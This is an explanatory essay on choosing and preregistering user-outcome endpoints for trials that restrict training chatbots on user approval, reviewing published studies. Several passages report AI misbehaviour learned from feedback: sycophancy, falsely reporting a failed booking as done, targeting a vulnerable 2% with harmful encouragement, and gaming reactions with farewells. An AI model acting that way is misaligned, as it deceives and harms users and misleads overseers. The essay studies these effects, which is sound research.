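# Choosing and preregistering user-outcome endpoints for experiments that restrict the optimisation of user-facing AI

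## The experiment, its two arms and what an endpoint decides

An optimisation restriction is a limit on how far, or on which signals, a developer trains a user-facing AI model by reinforcement learning. For example, a developer might rule out rewarding a chatbot for getting thumbs-up from users. To test whether such a limit helps users, researchers can train the same model with and without it, randomly assign people to one version or the other, and compare the two groups on an endpoint. An endpoint is an outcome defined by what the researchers measure, with which instrument, when, and how they summarise it for each group. People who enjoy a conversation more are not always better informed afterwards, so one version may do better on enjoyment and the other on knowledge. Researchers who choose the endpoint after seeing the data can therefore choose which version looks better. Preregistration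 prevents this by having researchers record their hypotheses, endpoints and analysis in a dated, unalterable document before they see any results.

### How ratings train a chatbot

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then show it examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning), and after that many of them use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those choices. In its usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, it gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers y to another reply y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

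P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Two replies with equal scores have even odds of winning, and a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward signal, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The raters are usually paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Companies also have a record of approval in their own users' reactions. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on an experiment described below, Carroll lists the attractions of these data: they are free, training on them can raise usage, and they could make the product more personal.

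A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to a reply. Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found in *CharacterFlywheel* that users of social chatbots often skipped the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and gave it at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. A model trained on such data can learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the evidence does not warrant it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with user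 feedback, because that person is likely to share the prompt's mistake. OpenAI also blamed the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, the model learned to report a successful booking. When only 2% of the users in a therapy-like setting rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to give those users such encouragement and treated the rest normally. Because the researchers wrote the users' reactions into the simulation, the experiment shows that a model trained this way can learn to target a weakness in some users, but not how common that weakness is among real people.

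### What a developer can restrict

The most direct restriction is to remove users' reactions from the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that the user would tap a heart (a "Love reaction"). Setting the weight on the heart reward to zero gives the restricted version. A restriction can also be partial. Nie and colleagues judged their models of user reactions too easy to game for direct reinforcement learning, but still used them to rank candidate replies. The top-ranked replies went into the next round of fine-tuning, so user approval still shaped the chatbot. A registered description of the restriction has to cover such indirect uses, or the restricted arm may still include much of the optimisation it is meant to exclude.

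A developer can also leave the reward alone and limit how far training may move the model. The usual device is a penalty. Training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts x and π's replies y. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's replies of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as π favours replies that π₀ would seldom have given. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence, so a larger β is a tighter restriction. (Shapira and colleagues write the penalty with 1/β, so in their notation a larger β is a looser restriction.) In the idealised solution, the new probability of a reply is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If one reply scores a point more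 than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 55 at β = 0.25.

A penalty of this kind applies regardless of what the reward favours. Shapira and colleagues proved that, when the penalty is heavy, the rate of agreement with a user's false belief changes by approximately the covariance between agreeing and reward, divided by the penalty's weight, β. A heavier penalty therefore limits the rise in sycophancy on prompts where agreeing replies score higher, but it also limits the fall on the other prompts, which were the majority in their data. Nie and colleagues measured divergence from a running average of earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and because that average moves, the penalty does not bound the model's total drift. After one version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic while real engagement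 per active user fell by 2.9%, they added a cruder limit, aiming to keep that win rate below 65%. They did this to protect engagement, so a restriction need not be aimed at users' welfare.

The remaining option is to change when people rate. Instead of rating immediately, they rate after the consequences are known or, as in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), after seeing a simulation of them. A model under this restriction may receive as much training as the comparison model, but with a different target.

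### Two training runs and a difference in means

Whichever restriction is at issue, the experiment has the same steps.

1. The researchers take one starting model and copy it.
2. They train one copy under the restriction and the other without it, and keep the prompts, the number of steps and all other rewards the same.
3. They assign users at random to one of the two models. The group with the restricted model is the restricted arm and the other group is the unrestricted arm. Chance decides who lands where, so the groups differ systematically only in the model.
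4. They measure the same outcome at the same time in both arms, including among people who have stopped using the chatbot.
5. They compare the arms.

Even a careful second step changes more than one thing at once. Han and colleagues found that putting weight on hearts diverted training effort from helpfulness, so removing hearts also strengthens whatever stays in the reward. The experiment estimates the combined effect of both changes.

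Write Y for the outcome. The treatment effect is the difference in means:

τ = E[Y | restricted] − E[Y | unrestricted]

The trial estimates the average effect on the outcome Y by subtracting one arm's average from the other's. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of Y gives the effect size d, which allows comparison between outcomes measured on different scales.

In the Meta trial, Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight on hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts per arm. Users gave a heart to 0.100% of replies from the zero-weight model and 0.128% of replies from the model with the heaviest weight. The restriction therefore lowers this endpoint by 0.028 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.037), which the paper reports as a 28% gain for the unrestricted model. The paper's interval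 treats every prompt as independent, but the trial randomised users, many of whom presumably sent several prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The 28% gain should remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but the 9.7% gain for the middle weight (p = 0.034) might not.

Whether the restriction helped depends on which endpoint is chosen as Y, because each endpoint has its own τ, and these can differ in sign. Measured by hearts, the restriction did harm. But the heaviest weight cut the score from the separate helpfulness reward model by 16%, so the restricted model does better on that score. A reward model's score does not measure users, but it shows how the choice of endpoint can reverse the result. The heaviest weight also raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to give hearts to farewells.

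How an endpoint summarises each arm can matter as much as what it measures. One of the two main measures in Nie and colleagues' tests is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all during the week. If one model drives away its less engaged users, that average can rise even though nobody has used the chatbot more, and random assignment no longer makes the remaining users in the two arms comparable. An average over all users avoids this problem but can hide harm to a small group. Suppose training harms only 2% of users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, and lowers their wellbeing by one standard deviation. The mean for the whole arm falls by 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

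Five kinds of outcome are the main candidates for Y. Session satisfaction is how much a user liked a conversation, as shown by a rating, a reaction or a decision to continue. Reported wellbeing is what people say about their mood, loneliness or satisfaction with life, usually over days or weeks. Belief accuracy is how closely a user's beliefs match the evidence after talking to the chatbot. Reliance and skill concern whether people rely on the system when they should, and what they can still do without it. Autonomy, the hardest to define, is whether users' choices remain their own, made for reasons they would endorse on reflection.

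A trial can measure all five if its registration ranks them. The primary endpoint determines the trial's conclusion, secondary endpoints qualify it, and exploratory endpoints only suggest hypotheses for later work. These ranks are easy to overlook once results arrive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a three-week study of 1,364 people, found that users of a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contacts than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). The researchers had registered this measure as exploratory and said so in the paper, yet the finding appears in the title. It may well be right, but because the measure was exploratory, another trial should confirm it.

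### Training, activations and instructions

A training restriction changes how the model behaves, and the new behaviour then affects the user. Most experiments on how a chatbot's manner affects people alter its behaviour without retraining the model, so they test only the second step.

The easiest way to create the two arms is to give the chatbot different instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues used hidden prompts that were identical on tone, formatting and conversational style and differed only in how the chatbot should treat the user's views. This isolates one behaviour, but the size of the difference between the arms depends on the researchers' wording, and two training runs might produce a much smaller difference.

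In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding multiples of a fixed vector to its internal activations, which made it more or less inclined to befriend the user. They tested five strengths, from −1 to +1, to get a dose–response curve, and participants could not easily undo the steering by typing their own instructions. Appeal peaked at moderate strength, so a small reduction in friendliness could raise or lower a user's ratings, depending on where the model started. To apply this result to a training restriction, researchers need to know where each trained model sits on the curve. Kirk and colleagues did something similar for existing products by scoring 100 models on the same scale, and the median 2025 release scored 0.28. Researchers could score a restricted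 and an unrestricted model in the same way, though real training changes many traits at once and the curve describes only one.

A restriction may also remove less sycophancy than a prompt can add. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. Even before post-training, every base model leaned towards an answer that somebody in the prompt had claimed was right. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint, including those given only supervised fine-tuning. Limiting reinforcement learning would therefore leave the bias towards claimed answers in place, and it might not fully prevent models from dropping correct answers.

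Some studies come closer by varying the optimisation without retraining the chatbot by reinforcement learning. At the chatbot company Chai, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used a reward model to reject weak replies before users saw them, and conversations became up to 70% longer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a reward model to choose, from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, the one predicted to shift the user's opinion most. For open-source models, this added 2.3 percentage points of persuasion. Shapira and colleagues showed mathematically that picking the best of several replies amplifies whatever the reward favours, much as training does, so these results are fair evidence about the direction of training's effects but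 weaker evidence about their size. The reward in the persuasion study was also opinion change, which a ban on user ratings would not remove.

### The nearest published trials

The trial by Han and colleagues has almost exactly the design discussed here: one starting model, training runs that differ only in the weight on users' reactions, random assignment and a difference in means. However, its only user endpoint is the rate of heart reactions, which the unrestricted models were trained to increase, so the restricted arm was very unlikely to do better on it. Nie and colleagues also ran week-long randomised tests between models trained from a shared checkpoint, but they varied the training algorithm or the source of the prompts and judged the results by engagement. Liang and colleagues measured outcomes beyond immediate satisfaction, using two versions of one small model and 200 participants.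 However, an AI judge supplied the training feedback, and the participants read pre-generated replies about hypothetical purchases.

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned real users to a model trained on user reactions or the same model trained without those reactions, and then measured their wellbeing, accuracy of beliefs, skill or autonomy. Companies may hold such results privately. Meta's tests show that the training runs and random assignment are already routine at scale, so a full trial would mostly add measurements of users after the chat ends.

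## How the choice of endpoint can favour one arm

Liang and colleagues measured four outcomes on the same shoppers, and which of their two models looks better depends on the outcome chosen. They trained two versions of Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. They trained the unrestricted version on a simulated customer's immediate ratings and the restricted version on ratings the customer gave after seeing how the purchase turned out.

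Each of the 200 human participants shopped for one item in one of ten scenarios, with ten people assigned to each combination of scenario and model. They saw three options and had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see which options met it. After up to two rounds of questions to the chatbot, they either bought an item or left, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

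The researchers also calculated a "true utility" for each participant. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable item scores −1. A suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1.

| Endpoint | Unrestricted (immediate ratings) | Restricted (hindsight ratings) | Effect size d | Which arm wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
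| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 | 0.05 | Unrestricted, by a negligible margin |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 | 0.79 | Restricted |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 | 0.79 | Restricted |
| Regret (items returned) | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.91 | Restricted |

The effect sizes are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in immediate ratings runs from about 0.33 points in favour of the unrestricted model to 0.23 points in favour of the restricted one. A trial that registered only this endpoint would have found no clear difference, and a developer could have concluded that training on immediate ratings does no harm. On the other three endpoints, the restricted model does clearly better (p ≤ 0.00005).

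### A small model of the reversal

At the end of the conversation, the shopper does not yet know whether the television has 8K resolution. The rating therefore depends on what the shopper expects, and the chatbot has just shaped those expectations. Liang and colleagues call this the foresight value:

V = E[U(s)], averaged over the states s that the user believes possible

Here, s is the state of the world (which televisions have 8K, for example) and U(s) is the benefit the user can expect in that state. Training can raise V by helping people buy better televisions, or by making them too optimistic about the ones they buy. Hindsight training averages over outcomes from a simulation that does not depend on the chatbot's replies, so training no longer rewards false claims about the television.

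Most endpoints lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose an endpoint gives weight 1 − w to real benefit, B, and weight w to momentary appeal, A:

Y = (1 − w)·B + w·A

Now suppose that unrestricted training changes benefit by −0.2 standard deviations and appeal by +0.5. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The treatment effect, restricted minus unrestricted, is then

τ = 0.2·(1 − w) − 0.5·w = 0.2 − 0.7·w

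The restricted arm scores 0.13 higher at w = 0.1 and 0.15 lower at w = 0.5. The arms tie at w = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so an endpoint that is more than 70% real benefit can still favour the wrong arm. Near the tie, a trial will probably report no difference, even though users in one arm have lost some real benefit, because that arm's appeal offsets the loss in the score.

More generally, if unrestricted training reduces benefit by b and increases appeal by a, the flip comes at w = b/(a + b). With a gain in appeal of only 0.1, the flip would come at w = 0.67. So an endpoint that is good enough for a lightly optimised chatbot may not be for one trained hard to please, unless the loss of benefit has grown in proportion to the gain in appeal.

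### Endpoints that repeat the reward signal

The easiest way to favour the unrestricted arm is to test it on what it was trained to raise, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. Their reward model's average score already correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use across ten earlier chatbots, which they had not trained directly for hearts. The trial is a sound check that the training worked, but it doesn't show whether the training helped anyone.

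Users tend to give hearts to farewells, and the optimised models learned to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The endpoint was hearts per reply, which can rise simply because conversations get shorter. If a user gives one heart per conversation and the average conversation shrinks from ten replies to eight, the rate rises by 25% although users give the same number of hearts. Some of the reported 28% gain could have arisen this way, so hearts per user would have been a safer endpoint.

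Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this compares different users, and people who already like the product may both give hearts and come back. The correlation doesn't show that training a model to collect hearts would make anyone return, let alone that returning would do them good.

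Measuring approval in several ways does not avoid the problem. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. One was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it, and another was the same model after further direct preference optimisation on the pooled ratings from the earlier study. Both models had already had preference training, so the difference between them was the additional training data.

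The further-trained model scored 4.3 points higher than the original on a 100-point preference scale, and participants would have paid 33 cents more a week for it. Both results come from asking people how much they liked the model, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first. When Kirk and colleagues looked at behaviour, participants wrote no more to the further-trained model than to the original. Ratings and willingness to pay picked the same favourite 72% of the time, whereas stated preferences and behaviour agreed only about 30–39% of the time.

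The study also gives a rough idea of what a preference rating measures. An AI grader scored replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised specificity by 0.46, sycophancy by 0.50 and relationship-seeking (presenting itself as a friend, not a tool) by 0.63. Ratings rose with each trait even after the researchers adjusted for reply length. Multiplying each increase by its association with ratings gives about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so the split is only suggestive, but it fits the weighting model. A little over half of the total comes from specificity, which users plausibly need, and the rest comes from traits that could please them without helping. The tuned models also wrote longer replies, and adjusting for this removed much of the advantage of the model trained on pooled ratings.

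### Endpoints that repeat the restriction

The restricted arm can have the same unfair advantage. If a developer trains a model to flatter less and then counts flattering phrases, the restricted arm will score better whether or not users benefit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a case close to this. The company scored replies for sycophancy, used the score as a reward signal in training, and reported that the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The live figures are evidence that the change carried over to real conversations. But they measure replies rather than user outcomes, and the two models differ in many ways besides this reward, so the figures cannot show that less sycophancy left users better off.

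An endpoint that penalises pleasantness amounts to a negative w in the weighting model. If w = −0.5 and unrestricted training adds 0.1 to benefit and 0.5 to appeal, the unrestricted arm's score changes by 1.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.10, so that arm loses even though its users are better off.

A model can score well on an endpoint that counts how often it agrees with users by resisting correction from any source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked models factual questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. In half the cases the model had been right and the claim was wrong, and in the other half the reverse. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But Opus was only slightly more likely to adopt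 the same kind of claim when it came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert. It did so 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet.

These are two commercial models, so the gap between them could have many causes. The researchers also tried to reduce sycophancy within single models, using instructions and, for the open models, steering of internal activations. Deference to users and deference to reliable sources fell together, with correlations of 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones. None of these interventions changed how a model was trained, so they don't show whether a training restriction would do the same. An experimenter can find out by scoring both arms on cases where the model should change its answer and on cases where it should not. If only the second kind is scored, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. *Mitigating LLM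 sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes the same weakness in its own metric, the share of answers that change when a user's opinion is added to the question. Such a model scores zero on it "for a reason unrelated to honesty".

The later rating in the shopping study can also favour the hindsight-trained chatbot. That chatbot learned from ratings that followed the outcome, so a second rating after the outcome is close to its own reward signal. In one of the paper's failure cases, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Learning afterwards that the racks do adjust would give this customer no reason to complain. True utility compares prices, so the score would reflect the omission, at 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1.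 True utility is the most convincing of the four endpoints because the researchers calculated it from facts about the products and neither chatbot had it as a training target.

### When researchers measure

Once buyers knew what they had bought, the average rating fell by 1.09 points among those who had used the unrestricted shopping model but barely changed in the restricted arm. The session took about five minutes, so in this case a delay of a minute or two in collecting the rating determined the result. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for wellbeing, argues more broadly that single-session ratings give too much weight to immediate relief and smooth conversation, even where disagreement would serve the user better in the long run.

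How long should a trial wait, then? Liang and colleagues derive a bound that helps. Suppose benefits count for less the later they come, shrinking by a factor γ each period, and suppose the benefit in any one period varies within a range R. A comparison of two models that follows users from period 0 to period N misses at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

of the true difference in total benefit. The largest difference possible is R/(1 − γ), so the trial misses at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of that maximum. If γ were 0.9 per week, for instance, 22 weeks of follow-up would bring the fraction down to about a tenth. The bound assumes that researchers observe the benefit throughout, and a single questionnaire at week 22 does not do that.

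Measuring outcomes late can favour the restricted arm. Comfort on a bad evening may be a real benefit, even if no trace of it remains a month later. If an unrestricted model is better at giving such comfort, an endpoint measured only in the last week will miss that benefit. Long follow-up also loses more participants, and a comparison of only those who remain is no longer fair.

Changes over time are also easy to credit to the wrong cause. For *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model every day for five days. Some used a plain model, and others used a version personalised with either past conversations or an intake survey. Several of the changes over the week came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. If everyone had used a personalised model, the researchers might well have credited personalisation with those changes.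 The same could happen in a trial of a restriction that reported how one arm changed between the first day and the fifth. Comparing both arms on the same day removes the shared effect of practice and familiarity.

### Which tasks the trial includes

Han and colleagues found the largest gains in hearts when people used the chatbot for role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A trial on a companionship app would therefore probably have found a larger advantage for the unrestricted model than a trial among people asking factual questions, even with the same models and endpoint.

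A trial's average effect is the average of its effects on each kind of task, weighted by that task's share of use. Suppose a restriction improves outcomes by 0.1 standard deviations on factual questions and worsens them by 0.2 in companionship, and these are the only two uses. The restricted arm will have better average outcomes if companionship makes up less than a third of use, and worse ones if it makes up more.

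In the shopping study, the task favoured the restricted model. The chatbot knew something the customer could not check, a false answer could close the sale, and the truth came out immediately afterwards. Few settings would expose the weakness of immediate ratings so clearly. If customers could have read the specifications, overselling would have gained the other model little and the two arms might have tied. The study therefore demonstrates the mechanism well, but it is a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect in ordinary use.

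The task does not always matter so much. In the PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the advantage of the tuned models did not vary detectably between free conversation, personal values, controversial topics and emotional wellbeing, although the training data had not covered emotional wellbeing. But all four were open conversations, and none included a task with a checkable answer, where a restriction is most likely to show a benefit.

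Researchers can weight tasks by their shares in usage records from before the trial, and keep those weights fixed. If they instead weight tasks by each arm's own usage, the model influences the weights. A chatbot that is good company will attract more companionship use, so its average will partly reflect what people chose to do with it.

### Averages that hide a harmed minority

An endpoint that measures the right thing, at the right time and on the right tasks, can still mislead when researchers average it over all users. Williams and colleagues gave an early warning of this in 2024, using simulated therapy clients. Each client's description suggested either independence or heavy reliance on the chatbot, which let the model identify the 2% who rewarded harmful encouragement. It still identified them when the descriptions no longer called them gullible. The models are small by present standards,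 so the study is now best read as history.

With 2% of users vulnerable, standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks did not detect the harmful behaviour, since the model scored the same after training as before. The researchers then added safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data in some runs. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, yet benchmark scores improved, so a trial that used such a benchmark as its endpoint would have reported progress.

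Averaging can do more than dilute such harm: it can turn it into an apparent gain. Suppose unrestricted training raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations for 98% of users and lowers it by a full standard deviation for the other 2%. The mean changes by

0.98 × 0.05 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.049 − 0.020 = +0.029

A trial with about 19,000 people per arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the unrestricted arm's gain over the restricted arm. The trial would be reported as showing that the training improves wellbeing, even though 20,000 out of a million users would be much worse off.

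An obvious remedy is to count people who are doing very badly, but it can fail as well. If wellbeing follows a bell curve and the vulnerable start out no different from anyone else, 2.28% of the restricted arm will fall more than two standard deviations below that arm's average. In the unrestricted arm the figure is 2.30%. The small gain for the majority lifts almost as many people over the line as the harm pushes under it. (The count works better if the vulnerable are already worse off to begin with.)

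Knowing in advance who is at risk helps far more. If a questionnaire before the trial could identify the vulnerable 2% exactly, the trial would need fewer than 20 of them per arm to detect a loss of one standard deviation, and screening about 1,000 recruits per arm would find them. Real questionnaires are less accurate. If only one in ten of the people flagged were vulnerable, the average loss in the flagged group would shrink to 0.055 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 5,200 flagged people per arm. Researchers also have to choose the predictor before seeing who did badly.

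A trial cannot count the people a model harmed, because each participant uses only one of the two models and nobody observes how that person would have fared with the other. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that experimental data can bound the fraction of people harmed but cannot identify it. For example, if 70% of the restricted arm and 72% of the unrestricted arm are doing well at the end, the averages are equally consistent with unrestricted training having harmed nobody and helped 2%, and with it having harmed 28% and helped 30%. Baseline information about participants can narrow this range, which is another reason to collect it.

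Few published examples involve real users. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reweighted the logs of an AI health coach to estimate what would happen if it always or never used tools such as web search or code. Always using them gave the higher overall score, but users with low health literacy and high confidence did worse on both satisfaction and task outcomes. The pilot had seven users, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

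An average can favour either arm in this way. A restriction could make answers slightly more accurate for most users but remove a warm manner that a few isolated people relied on. The average would then favour the restricted arm and obscure the harm to those few.

### A test for any proposed endpoint

Researchers could detect each of these biases by asking, before they adopt an endpoint, whether either arm could score better on it without users being better or worse off. Heart reactions fail this test because an AI can earn them with a well-placed farewell. A count of flattering phrases also fails, because deleting compliments lowers it whether or not the advice improves.

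Even true utility is not a completely neutral endpoint in the shopping study. Buying nothing scores 0 and the unrestricted model averaged −0.16, so a chatbot that talked every customer out of buying a television would have scored higher. Reporting both the average utility and the share of customers who bought a suitable item would reveal this problem.

Researchers can use a pilot to estimate how much an endpoint favours appealing answers. They can take a fixed set of answers, add compliments and a friendly sign-off to one copy without changing the substance, and show the two copies to separate random groups. In the weighting model, B stays the same and A rises, so any difference in the endpoint between the groups is w times the added appeal. If the additions are about as appealing as the change that unrestricted training brings, this difference estimates the bias to expect in the full trial.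 A second pilot can test for the opposite bias with answers that are equally sound but curter and slower to agree.

Both pilots assume that pleasantness is not itself a benefit. That is usually reasonable when the user asks a factual question. But someone who opened the chatbot because they were lonely may have come partly for kind words, so researchers have to decide whether to count those as a benefit before they choose an endpoint.

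## Session satisfaction and its use as a stand-in for lasting benefit

A rating at the end of a chat is one of the best records of how much the user liked the conversation, and if kind words count as a benefit in themselves, it measures that benefit directly. Because ratings are available within minutes, researchers and developers often also use them to predict whether users will be better off weeks later. That use needs evidence, and for chatbots trained on users' approval, the evidence so far is mostly discouraging.

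### What each instrument records

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but users decide whether to give them, so a difference between two arms may reflect who chose to rate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude and caution that such data may over-represent problematic conversations. Counting thumbs-up per assigned user, with zero for users who never rate, at least keeps the arms comparable.

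In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues used a rating slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". People use such scales differently, and a forced choice between models avoids that problem. When participants saw one opening reply from each of four models, the odds of choosing the model with further training on pooled ratings were 1.3 times the odds of choosing the original. But each extra 100 characters in a reply was associated with 57% higher odds of being the favourite. Choices are also noisy. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time, although they gave both answers in the same sitting. A side-by-side choice is also awkward in a trial of lasting effects, because every participant has to use both models.

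Willingness to pay measures the strength of a preference in money. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a participant names the most they would pay, the researchers draw a price at random, and the participant buys at that price only if it is no higher than the bid. Bidding more or less than the product is worth to them cannot benefit participants and may leave them worse off, so their best strategy is to bid exactly what it is worth to them. However, Kirk and colleagues asked for hypothetical bids, so their participants had no money at stake.

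Intention to return is usually measured with a single question about how likely the user is to bring similar problems to the same chatbot. Actual return is better evidence of what people do, but not necessarily of benefit. *Position* cites a reported case in which a user's sleep and eating deteriorated over days of absorbing conversation with an assistant, although those days would look like a success in usage data.

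### The case for letting users judge

Satisfaction responds quickly and strongly to differences between models, so trials that measure it can be small. If a restriction changes ratings by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs about 175 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the same restriction changes wellbeing a month later by 0.05 standard deviations, the trial needs about 6,300 people per arm and has to follow them for that month.

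Users know what they came for, which researchers often don't. A researcher who sets aside a user's approval in favour of a measure of what is good for them can be accused of paternalism. Sharma and colleagues, who take the risks of chatbots seriously, argue that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgement for the user's risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help. Following people's choices can also benefit them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, although the gains were uneven.

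The usual reply is that a user's judgement in the moment depends partly on what the chatbot has just told them. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the shoppers themselves lowered their ratings once they learned what they had bought, so nobody else had to overrule their judgement. When a conversation ends, users know best whether it was pleasant, but they cannot yet know whether the advice will work.

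Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to flag Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had happened. The share of thumbs-up was well below average where users had acted against their own values or taken on value judgements that were not theirs, and the transcripts often contained expressions of regret. The share was still above average where users had adopted false beliefs. The data are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people mark a conversation down when they notice the harm, and a person with a new false belief has not noticed it.

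Asking users again later therefore solves only part of the problem, because someone who still holds the false belief will still approve. An outside check is easy to justify on a factual question, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, but much harder to justify when reasonable people differ, for example over whether to apologise after a quarrel. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings could reflect people's lasting wish to defer to others, which is not always a mistake. Researchers can reduce the paternalism of an outside check by asking participants before the trial what they want from the chatbot and judging later outcomes against those answers. Measuring these outcomes takes nothing away from users, but the disagreement over paternalism affects them when a developer uses the results to withhold a model they prefer.

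### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has publicly described how it relied on user satisfaction and regretted it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major ChatGPT update combines many small changes to training, which staff first test separately. The April update to GPT-4o included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

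Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison of the old and new versions, with a small number of users. In these tests OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but most of their concerns were about tone, and the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

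The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company had changed the model's instructions by Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B test results are good.

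Every measure OpenAI lists for its A/B tests is a form of session satisfaction or use, and one of them, the thumbs rating, was also a new training target. A favourable result was therefore likely whether or not the update helped anyone. The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once and released no version that differed only in the thumbs signal, so the effect of that signal can't be isolated.

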